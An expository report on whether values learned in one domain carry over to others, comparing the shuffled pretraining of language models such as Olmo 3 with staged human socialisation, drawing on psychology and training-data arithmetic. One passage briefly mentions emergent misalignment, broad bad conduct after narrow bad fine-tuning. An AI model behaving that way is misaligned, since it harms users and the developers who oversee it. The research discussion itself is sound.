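# Do values transfer between domains in language models? Pretraining on everything at once compared with staged human experience

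## What it means for a value to be carried from one domain to another

A child learns honesty at home from parents who expect the truth about broken plates and unfinished homework. Years later, the same person sells a used car with a failing gearbox, a situation never discussed at home. If the seller tells the buyer about the fault, a value learned in the family has come to guide conduct in trade. If the seller keeps quiet, the value may not have carried over.

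Psychologists call the general phenomenon transfer of learning. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, define it as learning in one context that affects performance in another. One of their examples is that driving a car helps a person learn to drive a truck. Another, closer to the subject of this report, is that learning to get along with siblings may prepare a child to get along with other people.

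We can also ask whether a language model can acquire a value in one domain and then act on it in another. Language models are the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people consult about their families, businesses, health and politics. Each of these is a domain, an area of life with its own moral questions. A value here is a lasting tendency to favour or avoid certain acts or outcomes, and it has to show in conduct.

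### Three conditions

The used car story counts as transfer only if it meets three conditions. One domain, here the home, has to come first. The child has to acquire the value there, not just hear about it. And there has to be a later domain where nobody taught the child that value.

Without the last condition, there is only ordinary learning. A seller may be honest about gearboxes only because a first employer insisted on disclosing every defect, regardless of what happened at home. Perkins and Salomon give the example of a student who uses good grammar on the English test but not in everyday speech. The test shows ordinary learning, but the transfer the teacher hoped for is missing. They write that talk of transfer is "always at least implicitly contrastive", meaning that it assumes learning in one place and concerns effects beyond it. They concede that the line is blurry, since any later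 occasion differs from the lesson in some way, even if only in the time of day.

It seems better to call a tendency a value wherever it appears and then find out how far it extends, because making transfer part of the definition settles too much in advance. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of ten basic values many researchers now apply to models, defines the word more narrowly. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) holds that values by their nature transcend particular situations. Honesty, for example, may matter at work, in school, in business and politics, with family or with strangers, and this reach separates a value from a norm. Taken strictly, this definition requires transfer, so a child who is honest only at home has learned a house rule but not yet a value.

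Schwartz is more helpful on cases where a value seems not to transfer. People act on trade-offs among competing values, so the car seller who hides a gearbox fault may well value honesty but want the money more. One lie to a customer is therefore weak evidence that the seller is honest only with family. To find out, we would have to see how the same person handles an equally strong temptation to lie to family.

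### Why models are a problem case

People meet these domains roughly one after another, which this report calls staged exposure. A language model gets mixed exposure. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually take text from a "wild mix of authors", shuffle it at random and train the model on it. A story about a boy who admits to a lie can appear in the same early stretch of training as a complaint about a crooked dealer and a report on a minister who misled parliament.

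If that is right, no domain comes first, and there is no later domain where the model had no lessons, because it received lessons about trade alongside lessons about home. Two of the three conditions therefore seem to fail even without an experiment. The remaining condition, that the learner actually acquires the value, faces a separate difficulty, which concerns what a model learns when it learns to predict text.

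The challenge is aimed at one phase of training, though, and there are others.

### The phases of training

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose whole development the Allen Institute for AI has made public. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

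Midtraining follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more selected body of text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. They define it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and usually longer than the training that follows, in which developers continue training on general text mixed with specialised material such as code, mathematics or sample instructions. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, and a further short phase then taught the models to handle long documents. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, report that frontier models in general include a midtraining stage. Their recipe for NVIDIA's Nemotron models uses up to 500 billion tokens, most of them from software engineering.

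The model at this point is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has no settled character as an assistant. Post-training supplies that character, typically in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring process rewards the good ones. For the larger Olmo 3 model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

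Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can use them to study when something appeared, as well as whether it is there at the end. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, compared six base models with their finished versions. For three of the six, the developers had released the checkpoints in between, so the researchers could follow the change through each step of post-training.

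Training does have an order, even if pretraining mostly lacks one. Liu and colleagues describe midtraining as a coarse curriculum, which orders whole bodies of data but not individual examples. The Olmo and Nemotron recipes order data by skill, with code, mathematics and long documents coming late. Neither recipe puts material about family life before material about commerce. The line between base model and assistant is also blurred, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put sample instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later training. A value that appears in such a base model may therefore have come from midtraining rather than from the shuffled web data.

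### Knowing about a value and holding it

A model can describe cruelty without being cruel, just as a novelist can. Pretraining requires this ability because the model must predict the next word in swindlers' letters as well as honest ones, so it has to learn how swindlers write. Knowing what honesty demands is also not evidence of honesty, because a car dealer who lies well about gearboxes knows what an honest dealer would disclose.

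It is hard to tell whether a pretrained model meets the condition that the learner acquire the value, because shuffled text from every domain might give it excellent knowledge of honesty in all of them and no particular tendency to be honest in any. It is also unclear whose tendency is in question. Aydin and colleagues describe a pretrained model as a mixture of personas, which are characters with consistent traits that the model can represent and enact. For a base model, "holding" a value may only mean tending to enact characters who have that value when the prompt leaves the choice open.

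Two studies of finished assistants try to measure the gap between knowing a value and holding it. In one, *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that express four different values from Schwartz's list. To test knowledge, they named a value and asked four models to pick the action that fits it, and the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They then let ten models choose freely, compared the values expressed in those choices with the same models' answers to a standard values questionnaire, and found an average correlation of 0.32.

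These correlations are weak evidence that the models were only talking. The 47 people whose answers Huang and colleagues kept had a correlation of only 0.41 on the same comparison, and nobody infers from this that people have no values. Each correlation also rests on only ten points, one per value, and the "action" was ticking one of four options, which is quite different from actually selling a car.

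Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) came a little closer to measuring conduct in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. They gave models 4,941 situations in which a person wants guidance, asked which of the ten values the advice should encourage, and then had the models write the advice. A second model judged which values the advice favoured. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the match between stated and enacted values scored 0.45. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random labels about 0.30. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before replying lowered its score to 0.42. Two of the three other models also did worse with reasoning.

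Some of that shortfall comes from the judging model, which agreed with human annotators only to a kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a model that always acted on its stated values would therefore have scored below 1. Judging error is less likely to explain the difference between replying at once and reasoning first, since the same judge scored both. At the least, a model's stated values are a poor guide to what its advice will favour, so evidence about transfer has to come from how the model behaves.

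Other researchers look inside the model. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish an internalised moral framework from "moral mimicry", their term for matching surface patterns in moral language. They found directions along which the models' internal activity varies with a moral concept, and pushing the activity along one of these directions shifted the models' moral judgements predictably. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it shows that the internal structure affects the models' judgements. It doesn't show that the structure affects their conduct, since a person can judge moral questions soundly and still cheat.

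### Domains and moral foundations

Yu and colleagues looked for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These come from moral foundations theory, a proposal by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham that human morality draws on a handful of distinct concerns, to which later versions add liberty. Each moral foundation can apply in any domain. For example, hiding a bad gearbox from a buyer, copying in an exam and rigging a vote all violate fairness, though the first belongs to trade, the second to school and the third to politics.

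Conversely, one domain can contain several moral foundations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes the case of a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain. It serves there as an example of care in conflict with authority, while a study of domains would simply classify it as a case from medicine.

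The distinction matters because most measurements inside models are organized by foundation, while the question about transfer concerns domains. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity contains some piece of information. Each probe learned to separate sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences, using 40 pairs per foundation matched in length, structure and topic. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applies the same kind of test, also with 40 pairs per foundation, to checkpoints from early pretraining. Matching the topic is good practice because a probe for care might otherwise merely detect hospitals, but it also removes the domain from the comparison. Such a probe can show that a model distinguishes care from fairness without showing whether care in a hospital and care in a family are related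 inside the model.

One could train a probe on fairness within families and test it on fairness in markets. If the probe worked on both, that would show that the two share something, but it wouldn't establish transfer, which requires that one came from the other.

Huang and colleagues did sort by domain, with 600 situations each from work, finance, education, relationships and everyday ethics. Everyday ethics is an odd category, because ethical questions come up in the other four too. The domains formed two clusters based on the values in the models' choices, with relationships and everyday ethics in one and work, finance and education in the other. So the weight a model gives to different values varies with the setting. But the study tested models that had already been trained as assistants, and its design could not show where any of their values came from.

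Developmental psychologists who follow Elliot Turiel use "domain" in another sense, for the distinction between moral rules and mere conventions rather than for areas of life such as family, school or trade. Yu and colleagues rely on that sense when they use breaches of convention as a control.

### Four possible answers

There are four main ways in which the question could come out.

- Transfer fails to apply. A model is honest about cars, if it is, because its training text contained plenty about honesty in selling things. It learned the same value many times over, and nothing travelled.
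- Transfer applies only within post-training. There, developers do teach a limited set of lessons after the rest, and conduct may change in domains that the lessons never touched. Emergent misalignment, broad bad conduct after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, is the best-known candidate.
- Transfer applies in an altered form. Edward Thorndike, an educational psychologist of the early twentieth century, held that transfer depends on "identical elements" in two tasks. Perkins and Salomon add that the shared element can be very abstract: arteries and power lines both branch because both must deliver something to a region point by point. A model might extract an element of this kind from many domains at once, something like "do not let a person act on a belief you know to be false", and apply it to cases that no text covered. There would be an untaught domain but no first one.
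- Transfer would apply if training were staged. On this view the obstacle is the shuffling, which developers could change, as Aydin and colleagues propose when they call for raising models in something like the way people raise children.

The claim that transfer fails to apply is the only one that rules out the others, and only if it covers every phase of training. For example, a model could extract a common element during pretraining and show ordinary transfer during post-training, yet still have turned out differently if its developers had trained it on the family domain first.

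## The order in which people meet moral domains, and how far their values carry over

The idea of training a model on family life first is based on human childhood. In the familiar account, children learn right and wrong from their parents, then have to get along with classmates and teachers, then take a job, and at some point begin to vote and pay taxes, and what they learned early guides what they do later. The claim about order and the claim about carryover could each be false on its own. Children may meet the domains all at once, or they may meet them in order without applying what they learned at home to the later ones.

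### Family first

The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann describe this order in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966). Primary socialisation makes a child a member of society, normally within a family. Secondary socialisation later introduces that member to a new sector of society, such as a trade or profession. Small children can't choose their parents and have little to compare them with, so they take their parents' world for the only one there is. A trainee accountant knows that most people aren't accountants, and can set the role aside outside work.

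Berger and Luckmann also explain how a rule learned in the family might come to apply outside it. A small boy first learns that his mother is angry because he has just spilled his soup, and then that she is angry whenever he spills it. When he finds that his father, grandmother and sister agree with her, he concludes that one does not spill soup. The rule no longer mentions any person or occasion, so he can apply it at a neighbour's table. Anyone who teaches him later, such as an employer, has to work with a person others have already formed.

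This is a theory without measurements behind it, but some early figures do support the family's head start, at least for moral knowledge. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May described tests of children's moral knowledge in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* and asked where that knowledge came from. Children's scores correlated at about 0.55 with their parents' scores, 0.35 with their friends' and close to zero with their teachers'. Genes and social class could explain much of the resemblance to parents. Hartshorne and May studied conduct separately.

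### Several domains in one day

Children meet moral domains in a less fixed order than the familiar account suggests. Those on family farms encounter work at home, before they start school. In rich countries most three-year-olds attend some kind of nursery, so a child may quarrel over toys with strangers, watch a parent return excess change at a shop, and quarrel with a brother at home, all on the same day. Picture books and television also introduce children to thieves, soldiers and kings.

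Recordings of small children give some idea of how early they encounter these distant matters. In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched about a million utterances from conversations between English-speaking children aged one to six and their caregivers, starting from a dictionary of some 2,000 moral words. They then used human judgements of 1,371 utterances to help separate moral uses of these words from other uses, such as "fair" in "a trip to the fair".

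Words for care and harm made up more than 95% of the children's moral talk at age one. Fairness passed 10% by age six, authority reached 5% by age five, and loyalty never exceeded 2%. These figures show the order in which moral foundations appear in children's speech, but they are weak evidence about domains. The rarer words are more informative. Two-year-olds already used "police" and "punish", though much less often than "help" and "hurt", and presumably few of them had dealt with the police. One child in the sample objects that a dragon can't even kill the knight. Children this young talk about crime and combat because they have heard about them from adults and stories.

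Ramezani and colleagues also ran something close to a transfer test. They trained simple classifiers on moral sentences from the children's and caretakers' talk, then had them label tweets, Reddit comments and everyday social rules written by adults. The classifiers did better than chance, and the best did about as well as similar classifiers trained on adult material. However, the best ones used word meanings learned from large bodies of adult text, and classifiers limited to the words in the recordings did worse. Even so, talk between toddlers and parents seems to contain much of what it takes to recognise a moral matter in adult life, though testing whether conduct carries over would require a different kind of test.

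### Tempting the same children in different places

In *Character and Consistency*, the philosopher John Doris distinguishes stable traits from consistent ones. A trait is stable if it shows again whenever much the same situation recurs. It is consistent if it shows across widely different situations, including some that make the behaviour difficult. Doris adds that we learn nothing about a person's character from a situation in which nearly everyone behaves well. Cross-domain transfer requires consistency. A public servant who is honest at work but deceives a spouse may be stable in both roles, but the honesty does not carry over from work to marriage.

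Measuring consistency requires tempting the same people in several settings. May started small, with 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. Time reported that 3% of them cheated in examinations even when teachers were watching closely. When teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheats passed notes.

Hartshorne and May's full investigation, published as *Studies in Deceit* (1928), covered nearly 11,000 children aged 8 to 16. In one procedure, the researchers secretly recorded pupils' test answers, then returned the papers with a key so that pupils could mark their own work. Any changed answer showed that a pupil had cheated. In another, pupils had to mark small circles with their eyes shut, and a high score meant they had peeped. Some children took tests home and promised not to look anything up. In athletic contests, children reported their own results after a researcher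 had quietly noted what they could do. Other tests used party games that gave children a chance to cheat and puzzles that came with a coin that children could steal. A questionnaire later asked the children whether they had cheated, giving them a chance to lie.

Almost every child cheated on at least one test, but few cheated on all of them. The average correlation between one test and another was about 0.23, which means that two tests typically shared only about 5% of their variation (0.23 squared). A teacher who knew which pupils had copied from the answer key would therefore have learned very little about who would peep at the party. Children's behavior in two nearly identical situations correlated much more highly, even months apart, so their honesty was what Doris would call fairly stable over time but barely consistent across different situations.

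Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of specific habits, and that a child behaves similarly in two situations to the extent that the situations are alike. This applies Thorndike's idea of identical elements to morals, and it implies that values carry over little between dissimilar situations. It also suggests that "domain" may be too large a unit, because even two ways of cheating on schoolwork could be only weakly correlated. Doris similarly expects conflicting traits within a single domain as well as between domains.

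The low correlations have other possible explanations. A single test of a child on one afternoon is a noisy measurement. The temptations were also unequal, since a boy who cares about athletics but not spelling has more reason to cheat in the athletic contest than in class. Some children may not have seen peeping in a party game as dishonest.

*Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (Burton, 1963) reanalyzed Hartshorne and May's data, keeping only the more reliable tests, about half a dozen, and found a single factor that accounted for 35% to 43% of the variation in scores. This looks more like a redescription of their result than the rebuttal it is often presented as, because weak correlations between tests are enough to produce a factor of that size. If six tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the largest common component accounts for (1 + 5*r*)/6 of the variation, which is 17% when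 *r* = 0 and 36% when *r* = 0.23. Burton agreed with Hartshorne and May that children don't divide into the honest and the dishonest, and added only that each child has some general tendency toward honesty or dishonesty that applies to every temptation.

A weak tendency of this kind can still matter a lot over time. Seymour Epstein made the general argument in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that single acts are hard to predict but averages over many acts are much easier. If single tests correlate at *r*, the standard formula gives a correlation of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) between the combined scores on two sets of *k* tests. For nine tests at 0.23, that is 0.73. So a parent could reasonably say that one daughter is more honest than the other and still have little idea which of them will cheat on a given occasion.

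Burton's explanation of the general tendency is more relevant to transfer than the factor itself. A child can generalise from one temptation to another because they look and feel alike, as Hartshorne and May thought. But a child whose parents call copying, peeping and keeping the coin "cheating" also has a reason to treat them alike, even if they don't look or feel alike. A value learned at home could then carry over to a car dealership, where nothing looks familiar, if the seller thinks of keeping quiet about the gearbox as cheating.

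These figures don't show that values transferred. If a child who is honest at school is also honest at a party, the child may have learned honesty at school and carried it over, the parents may have taught it for both settings, or the child may be timid everywhere. Hartshorne and May observed children after the lessons and had no record of which came first.

### Reasoning that applies to any subject

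The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought research of this kind had looked for the wrong thing, and mocked the search for separate traits such as honesty as a "bag of virtues". He proposed in *Stage and Sequence* (1969) that people instead develop a way of reasoning about morality. In his account, children begin by judging acts by punishment and their own advantage. Later they appeal to what others approve of, and then to law and social order. Some adults go on to judge the law itself by general principles.

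Kohlberg interviewed people about moral dilemmas and identified their stage based on the reasons they gave. In the best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying, and he must decide whether to steal a drug that might save her but that he can't afford. Two people can both say that Heinz should not steal it and still be at different stages, if one says he would go to prison and the other says society depends on respect for property.

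Kohlberg held that each stage is a structured whole, so someone who has reached it will use it on every subject. This is a strong prediction about transfer, and an unusual one because the form of argument carries over rather than any particular value. A teenager who learns in school why rules must bind everyone should reason the same way about taxes years later, without further lessons.

Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues found support for this in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), which followed 58 American boys over 20 years. A typical participant did about two thirds of his reasoning at one stage and nearly all of the rest at a neighbouring one. However, the dilemmas were hypothetical and came from Kohlberg's standard set. In *Managers' Moral Reasoning* (1990), James Weber gave managers both the Heinz dilemma and dilemmas from business. They tended to reason at a lower stage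 about the business cases, which is the kind of unevenness between domains that the theory was supposed to exclude.

Elliot Turiel, who had worked with Kohlberg, rejected the single sequence of stages. *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983) argues that children distinguish between kinds of rules from an early age. They think hitting is wrong because it hurts someone, even if the teacher permits it, whereas calling a teacher by her first name is wrong only if there is a rule against it. Children also come to regard some matters, such as their choice of friends, as personal.

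In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981), Judith Smetana asked children aged about two and a half to five whether various acts would still be wrong if there were no rule against them, and whether they would be wrong at home or in another school. The children judged offences such as hitting to be wrong in more of these situations than breaches of classroom routine, such as not sitting on the rug at story time.

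If this is right, some values hardly need to transfer between domains. A three-year-old who has attended only one nursery can already say that hitting would be wrong in another, because she ties the rule to the harm rather than the place. She treats rules about the rug as specific to her own nursery. Cross-domain transfer would then depend on how a person classifies the new case. A car seller may know that deceiving people is wrong but not see that this applies to staying silent about a car's faults, because the seller regards silence as a custom of the trade, much as players regard bluffing at poker.

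Smetana's evidence, like Kohlberg's, consists of judgements, and children who say that hitting is wrong also hit. Her evidence is therefore compatible with Hartshorne and May's results. A child might sincerely believe that cheating is wrong in every situation and still cheat whenever the temptation is strong enough.

### How a reward in one setting could spread to others

Kohlberg and Turiel say little about the moment when an experience turns into a lasting tendency to act, which is where shard theory starts. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, both AI safety researchers, set out the theory on the research website AI Alignment Forum. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) is a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner was a researcher.

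Their example is friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds. Through a process Pope and Turner call credit assignment, the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. It also makes related thoughts more likely in related situations. After enough of these events, the person has a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. In this theory, human values are made up of shards, which compete to shape the person's plan when several are active at once.

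Suppose a child admits to breaking a plate and a relieved parent hugs her. According to shard theory, the hug strengthens whatever she was thinking just before. If she was thinking "Tell people the truth", that thought would later apply to selling a car, but "Tell Mum before she finds out" would not. The theory is therefore compatible with both transfer and its absence, depending on which thoughts were active at the time and whether a later situation brings them back. This makes it hard to test against data such as Hartshorne and May's.

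The theory implies more clearly that order matters, because early values help select the experiences that form later ones. A child who has learned to enjoy confiding in people, for example, will look for friends who welcome it, and their response will strengthen the tendency. Two people who received the same rewards in a different order could therefore end up with different values. This is a stronger claim than is usual in the familiar account of family, school and work.

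One objection to this theory of conditioning is that people also imitate others and learn a great deal from what they are told. An apprentice mechanic can hear that hiding faults is fraud, connect this with what his parents said about owning up, and change his behaviour before anyone has rewarded him for it. Conscious plans can also override conditioned habits, although they often fail to, as when people diet. Such top-down influence should make values less tied to context than reward alone would. As in Burton's point about names, a thought connects situations that have little else in common.

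Pope and Turner hold that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch, guided by fairly crude inborn rewards. Critics also object that people differ in their values partly because they differ in their genes. In *Meta-analysis of the Heritability of Human Traits Based on Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015), Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined results on 17,804 traits from more than 14 million twin pairs. They found an average heritability of 0.49, so genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people in the populations studied. Heritability estimates for political values are around 40%.

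Pope replies that shard theory limits how genes can influence values but doesn't predict how much they do, and guesses that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. This defence seems fair, because genes could make approval more rewarding to one child than to another, and the two would then learn different things from the same parents.

Heritability is a more serious problem for claims about transfer. A woman may be considerate both at home and at work because of an inherited temperament, not because she applied lessons from one to the other. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin, in *Prosocial Behavior From Early to Middle Childhood* (2006), studied how helpful and considerate parents rated their twins, using more than 9,000 pairs. At age two, the environment that the twins shared accounted for 47% of the differences between children and genes for 32%. By age seven, the figures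 were 3% and 61%. If lessons from home accumulated and spread, one would expect the shared environment's contribution to fall less than it did.

In *Where Is the Child's Environment?* (1995), Judith Rich Harris argued from findings like these that children learn separately how to behave at home and how to behave outside it, and that the lessons that last come mainly from the peer group. Harris's best illustration is the children of immigrants. They may speak their parents' language at home, but they speak their friends' language everywhere else, and it usually becomes their main language as adults.

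This probably goes too far for values. Heritability figures describe differences between people, so a lesson that nearly every family teaches doesn't show up in them. If all parents taught their children not to steal, and all children carried this into adult life, the measured influence of the family would be zero even though the lesson had transferred completely. Language is also unusually easy to keep separate by setting. But Harris was right that a resemblance between home life and later conduct doesn't show that one produced the other.

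### Early adulthood

Young adults' political attitudes still change, which suggests that the family leaves room for later domains to change people's values. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested two hypotheses about when attitudes change. Under the impressionable years hypothesis, people are highly open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less so soon afterwards. Under the other, they become steadily more resistant throughout life. Krosnick and Alwin used American election surveys from between 1956 and 1980 that interviewed the same adults repeatedly, and a statistical model to separate real change from careless or inconsistent answers. The youngest adults' political attitudes were the least stable, and stability rose quickly with age and then levelled off. People over 65 also answered less consistently, but by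 the model's estimates this was random error.

Later work supports the beginning of this curve better than the end. Penny Visser and Krosnick, in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (1998), found that people were more open to attitude change in early adulthood and old age than in between. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), found that lasting change was rare among American adults on most questions. Their respondents were 18 or older, so their views may have mostly formed before the first interview.

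Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo report in *Growing Up in a Recession* (2014) that Americans who lived through a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were later more likely to think that success depends on luck, and more in favour of government redistribution. This could be a case of transfer from work to politics, in which someone who can't find a job despite trying hard becomes more sympathetic to the poor in general. It could also be ordinary political learning, because people hear a lot about recessions in the news and election campaigns.

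This evidence covers attitudes, mostly political ones, that people report to interviewers, so we can't safely infer from it that a 20-year-old's honesty is equally open to revision. But it counts against the idea that primary socialisation fixes people's values and that they simply apply those values in later domains.

### Hearing about a domain and acting in it

The staged picture is most accurate as a description of when people take on responsibility. They hear about most moral domains early and together, but they begin to act in them roughly one after another. A four-year-old has heard about theft and punishment and has watched adults buy and sell, but she has never had to decide whether to tell a buyer about a fault, and probably won't have to for another fifteen years. The decisions she makes that affect other people concern her family and a few playmates. School adds some decisions,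 and work and politics add others much later.

Nobody knows how much this order contributes to adult values. Researchers can't arrange for some children to meet commerce before family, and laboratory comparisons of blocked and interleaved learning cover only hours or weeks of practice. A child given adult responsibilities in every domain at once might turn out much the same.

Children also meet a mixture of moral domains, starting in their second year, so they differ less from language models than they would if they knew only the family at first. But while children hear about everything, they act in only a small part of it, among people who respond to what they do. A model in pretraining predicts text about every domain without interacting with anyone.

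## What a model is shown during pretraining, and how mixed it is

During pretraining, a model rarely goes long without seeing text from any given domain. For Olmo 3, we can estimate these gaps fairly closely, and for most domains they last seconds.

### One training step

Before training starts, the developers shuffle their documents, which include web pages, scientific papers and computer programs. They join the documents end to end and cut the text into sequences of equal length, 8,192 tokens for Olmo 3. A batch is the set of sequences that the model processes between updates to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions.

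At each position in the batch, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error there is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If *q* was 50% the error is 0.69, and if *q* was 1% it is 4.6. The training program averages these errors over the whole batch and calculates, for each weight, how the average would change if that weight rose slightly. The resulting list, with one number per weight, is the gradient. In the simplest version of training, the program then makes one small change to all the weights:

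new weights = old weights − *ηg*

Here *g* is the gradient and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. The program then moves on to the next batch.

Ettinger and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens, for the smaller model. Training on 5.93 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 1.4 million steps, each lasting about a second at the speed they report. The larger model used batches twice that size and trained for about 656,000 steps.

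### Every domain in one update

The data mix for Olmo 3 came from a method that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe. They treat a mix as a list of shares, where *p*₁ is the share of training tokens from the first domain, *p*₂ the share from the second, and so on. Their "domains" are any groups of documents with a common source or topic, not only moral domains, but the arithmetic is the same. The average error over a batch is a weighted average of the errors in each domain, so the gradient is a weighted sum too:

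*g* = *p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*g*ₘ

Each *g*ᵢ is the gradient that the text from domain *i* would produce alone. The shares in any one batch are the actual ones, which vary a little by chance around the planned ones.

In a batch that is 50% family stories, 30% text about trade and 20% text about politics, the family stories alone might push a particular weight up by 0.2, the trade text alone might push it up by 0.1, and the political text alone might push it down by 0.4. The combined push is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.05, so the weight rises slightly. Its new value doesn't show how much each domain contributed. In staged training, family stories alone would have moved the weight for a long time before any text about trade arrived.

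Text from one domain can also change the model's predictions in another. For a small step, the error on domain *j* changes by approximately

−*η*(*p*₁ *g*₁·*g*ⱼ + *p*₂ *g*₂·*g*ⱼ + … + *p*ₘ *g*ₘ·*g*ⱼ)

The dot means multiplying two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If training on family stories and training on trade text require many of the same changes, the product of their gradients is positive, and the family stories improve the model's predictions about trade. This is only a little like transfer, because the same batch also trains the model on trade, and the improvement is in prediction rather than conduct. Two domains may also depend on mostly different weights. The product of their gradients would then be close to zero, and the model would learn each domain separately in the same update.

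### How often a domain is missing from a batch

If a share *p* of all documents belongs to some domain, the chance that a random batch of *B* documents contains none from that domain is (1 − *p*)ᴮ. For a batch of 512 documents, that chance is about 0.6% when the domain's share is 1%, and about 60% when its share is 0.1%.

Olmo 3's batches contain 512 sequences, but a sequence usually holds several documents. The average document is about 1,500 tokens long, so a batch for the smaller model has roughly 2,700 documents. A batch is therefore much less likely to lack a given kind of text than if each sequence held only one document.

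| Domain's share of documents | Chance of none in 512 documents | Chance of none in 2,700 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 60% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 76% |

Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply about 0.11% of the documents in Olmo 3's mix. An average batch therefore has three of their pages, and about one batch in twenty has none.

A domain that is missing from many batches still comes back soon. If it makes up 0.1% of documents and each batch holds 512, the chance that it is missing from ten batches in a row is only about 0.6%. Most developers also use an optimiser that blends in the gradients of recent steps, so a domain absent from one batch still affects the update. An obscure subject, with one document in a million, would come up about every six minutes in the smaller model's training, and nearly 4,000 times in all. These gaps don't amount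 to stages, because the model changes only slightly at each step.

There is much less mixing within a single document. A page about a divorce is usually entirely about family, though shuffling may place it between a phone review and a chemistry paper. The weight update combines these domains, but a single text only occasionally does, for example in a novel about a family business. A model is therefore trained on far fewer examples of people applying at work what they learned at home than of home or work separately.

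### Unequal shares

Ordinary web pages make up 76.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. The rest is nearly all mathematics. Most of the code and mathematics presumably has no moral content.

The share of the text that concerns each moral domain is harder to estimate. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics, including politics, health, religion, crime and law, and finance and business. None of the topics was family, so stories about parents and children probably ended up under social life, home and hobbies, or literature. Their classifier recognised social life less reliably than any other topic.

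Chen and colleagues trained many small models on different mixes, tested them on mathematics, code and common-sense questions, and used the scores to predict which mix would do best. The resulting mix gave science and software a much larger share than they have on the web. Nobody chose the shares with values in mind, so a moral domain's share of Olmo 3's pretraining data is largely a by-product of what helps a model with mathematics and programming.

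Within each web topic, Ettinger and colleagues also discarded the 40% of text that scored lowest for quality and repeated the best text up to seven times. Their quality classifier was trained on examples that included chatbot conversations and explanations for laypeople, so a rambling forum post about a family quarrel would probably score badly.

Filters of this kind can favour some people's writing over others'. Gururangan (2024), in *Data-Centric Methods for Decentralizing Large Language Models*, applied the quality filter from OpenAI's early model GPT-3 to articles from American school newspapers. Articles tended to score higher if they came from areas with more expensive homes and more educated adults. Yet the filter gave news outlets with high and low factual reliability about the same scores. Olmo 3's classifier is different and may not share these biases, but in both cases a developer's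 idea of good writing determines whose experience of school or work the model learns from.

Ettinger and colleagues kept only web pages that their software identified as English, so other languages are mostly missing. A model trained this way is shown writing about family, trade and politics all at once, but mainly by English speakers.

### The change of mix near the end

The mix of text stays roughly constant through pretraining and then changes sharply at midtraining. Web pages fall from 76% of Olmo 3's tokens to about 27%. Synthetic mathematics rises to about 19% and code to 20%, and most of the rest is artificial questions and answers, worked reasoning and sample instructions. Text about ordinary life therefore becomes scarcer just before post-training. This midtraining mix was not designed to teach values.

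Within midtraining the order is random again, and the developers treat its effects as noise. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the Olmo 2 team trained several copies of a model on the same midtraining data in different random orders, then averaged their weights. Ettinger and colleagues did the same with two copies of the larger model in the next generation, Olmo 3. The averaged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher in mathematics than the two copies. The researchers had no comparable test of values, so we don't know whether the copies differed morally.

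### Tracing moral answers back to the training text

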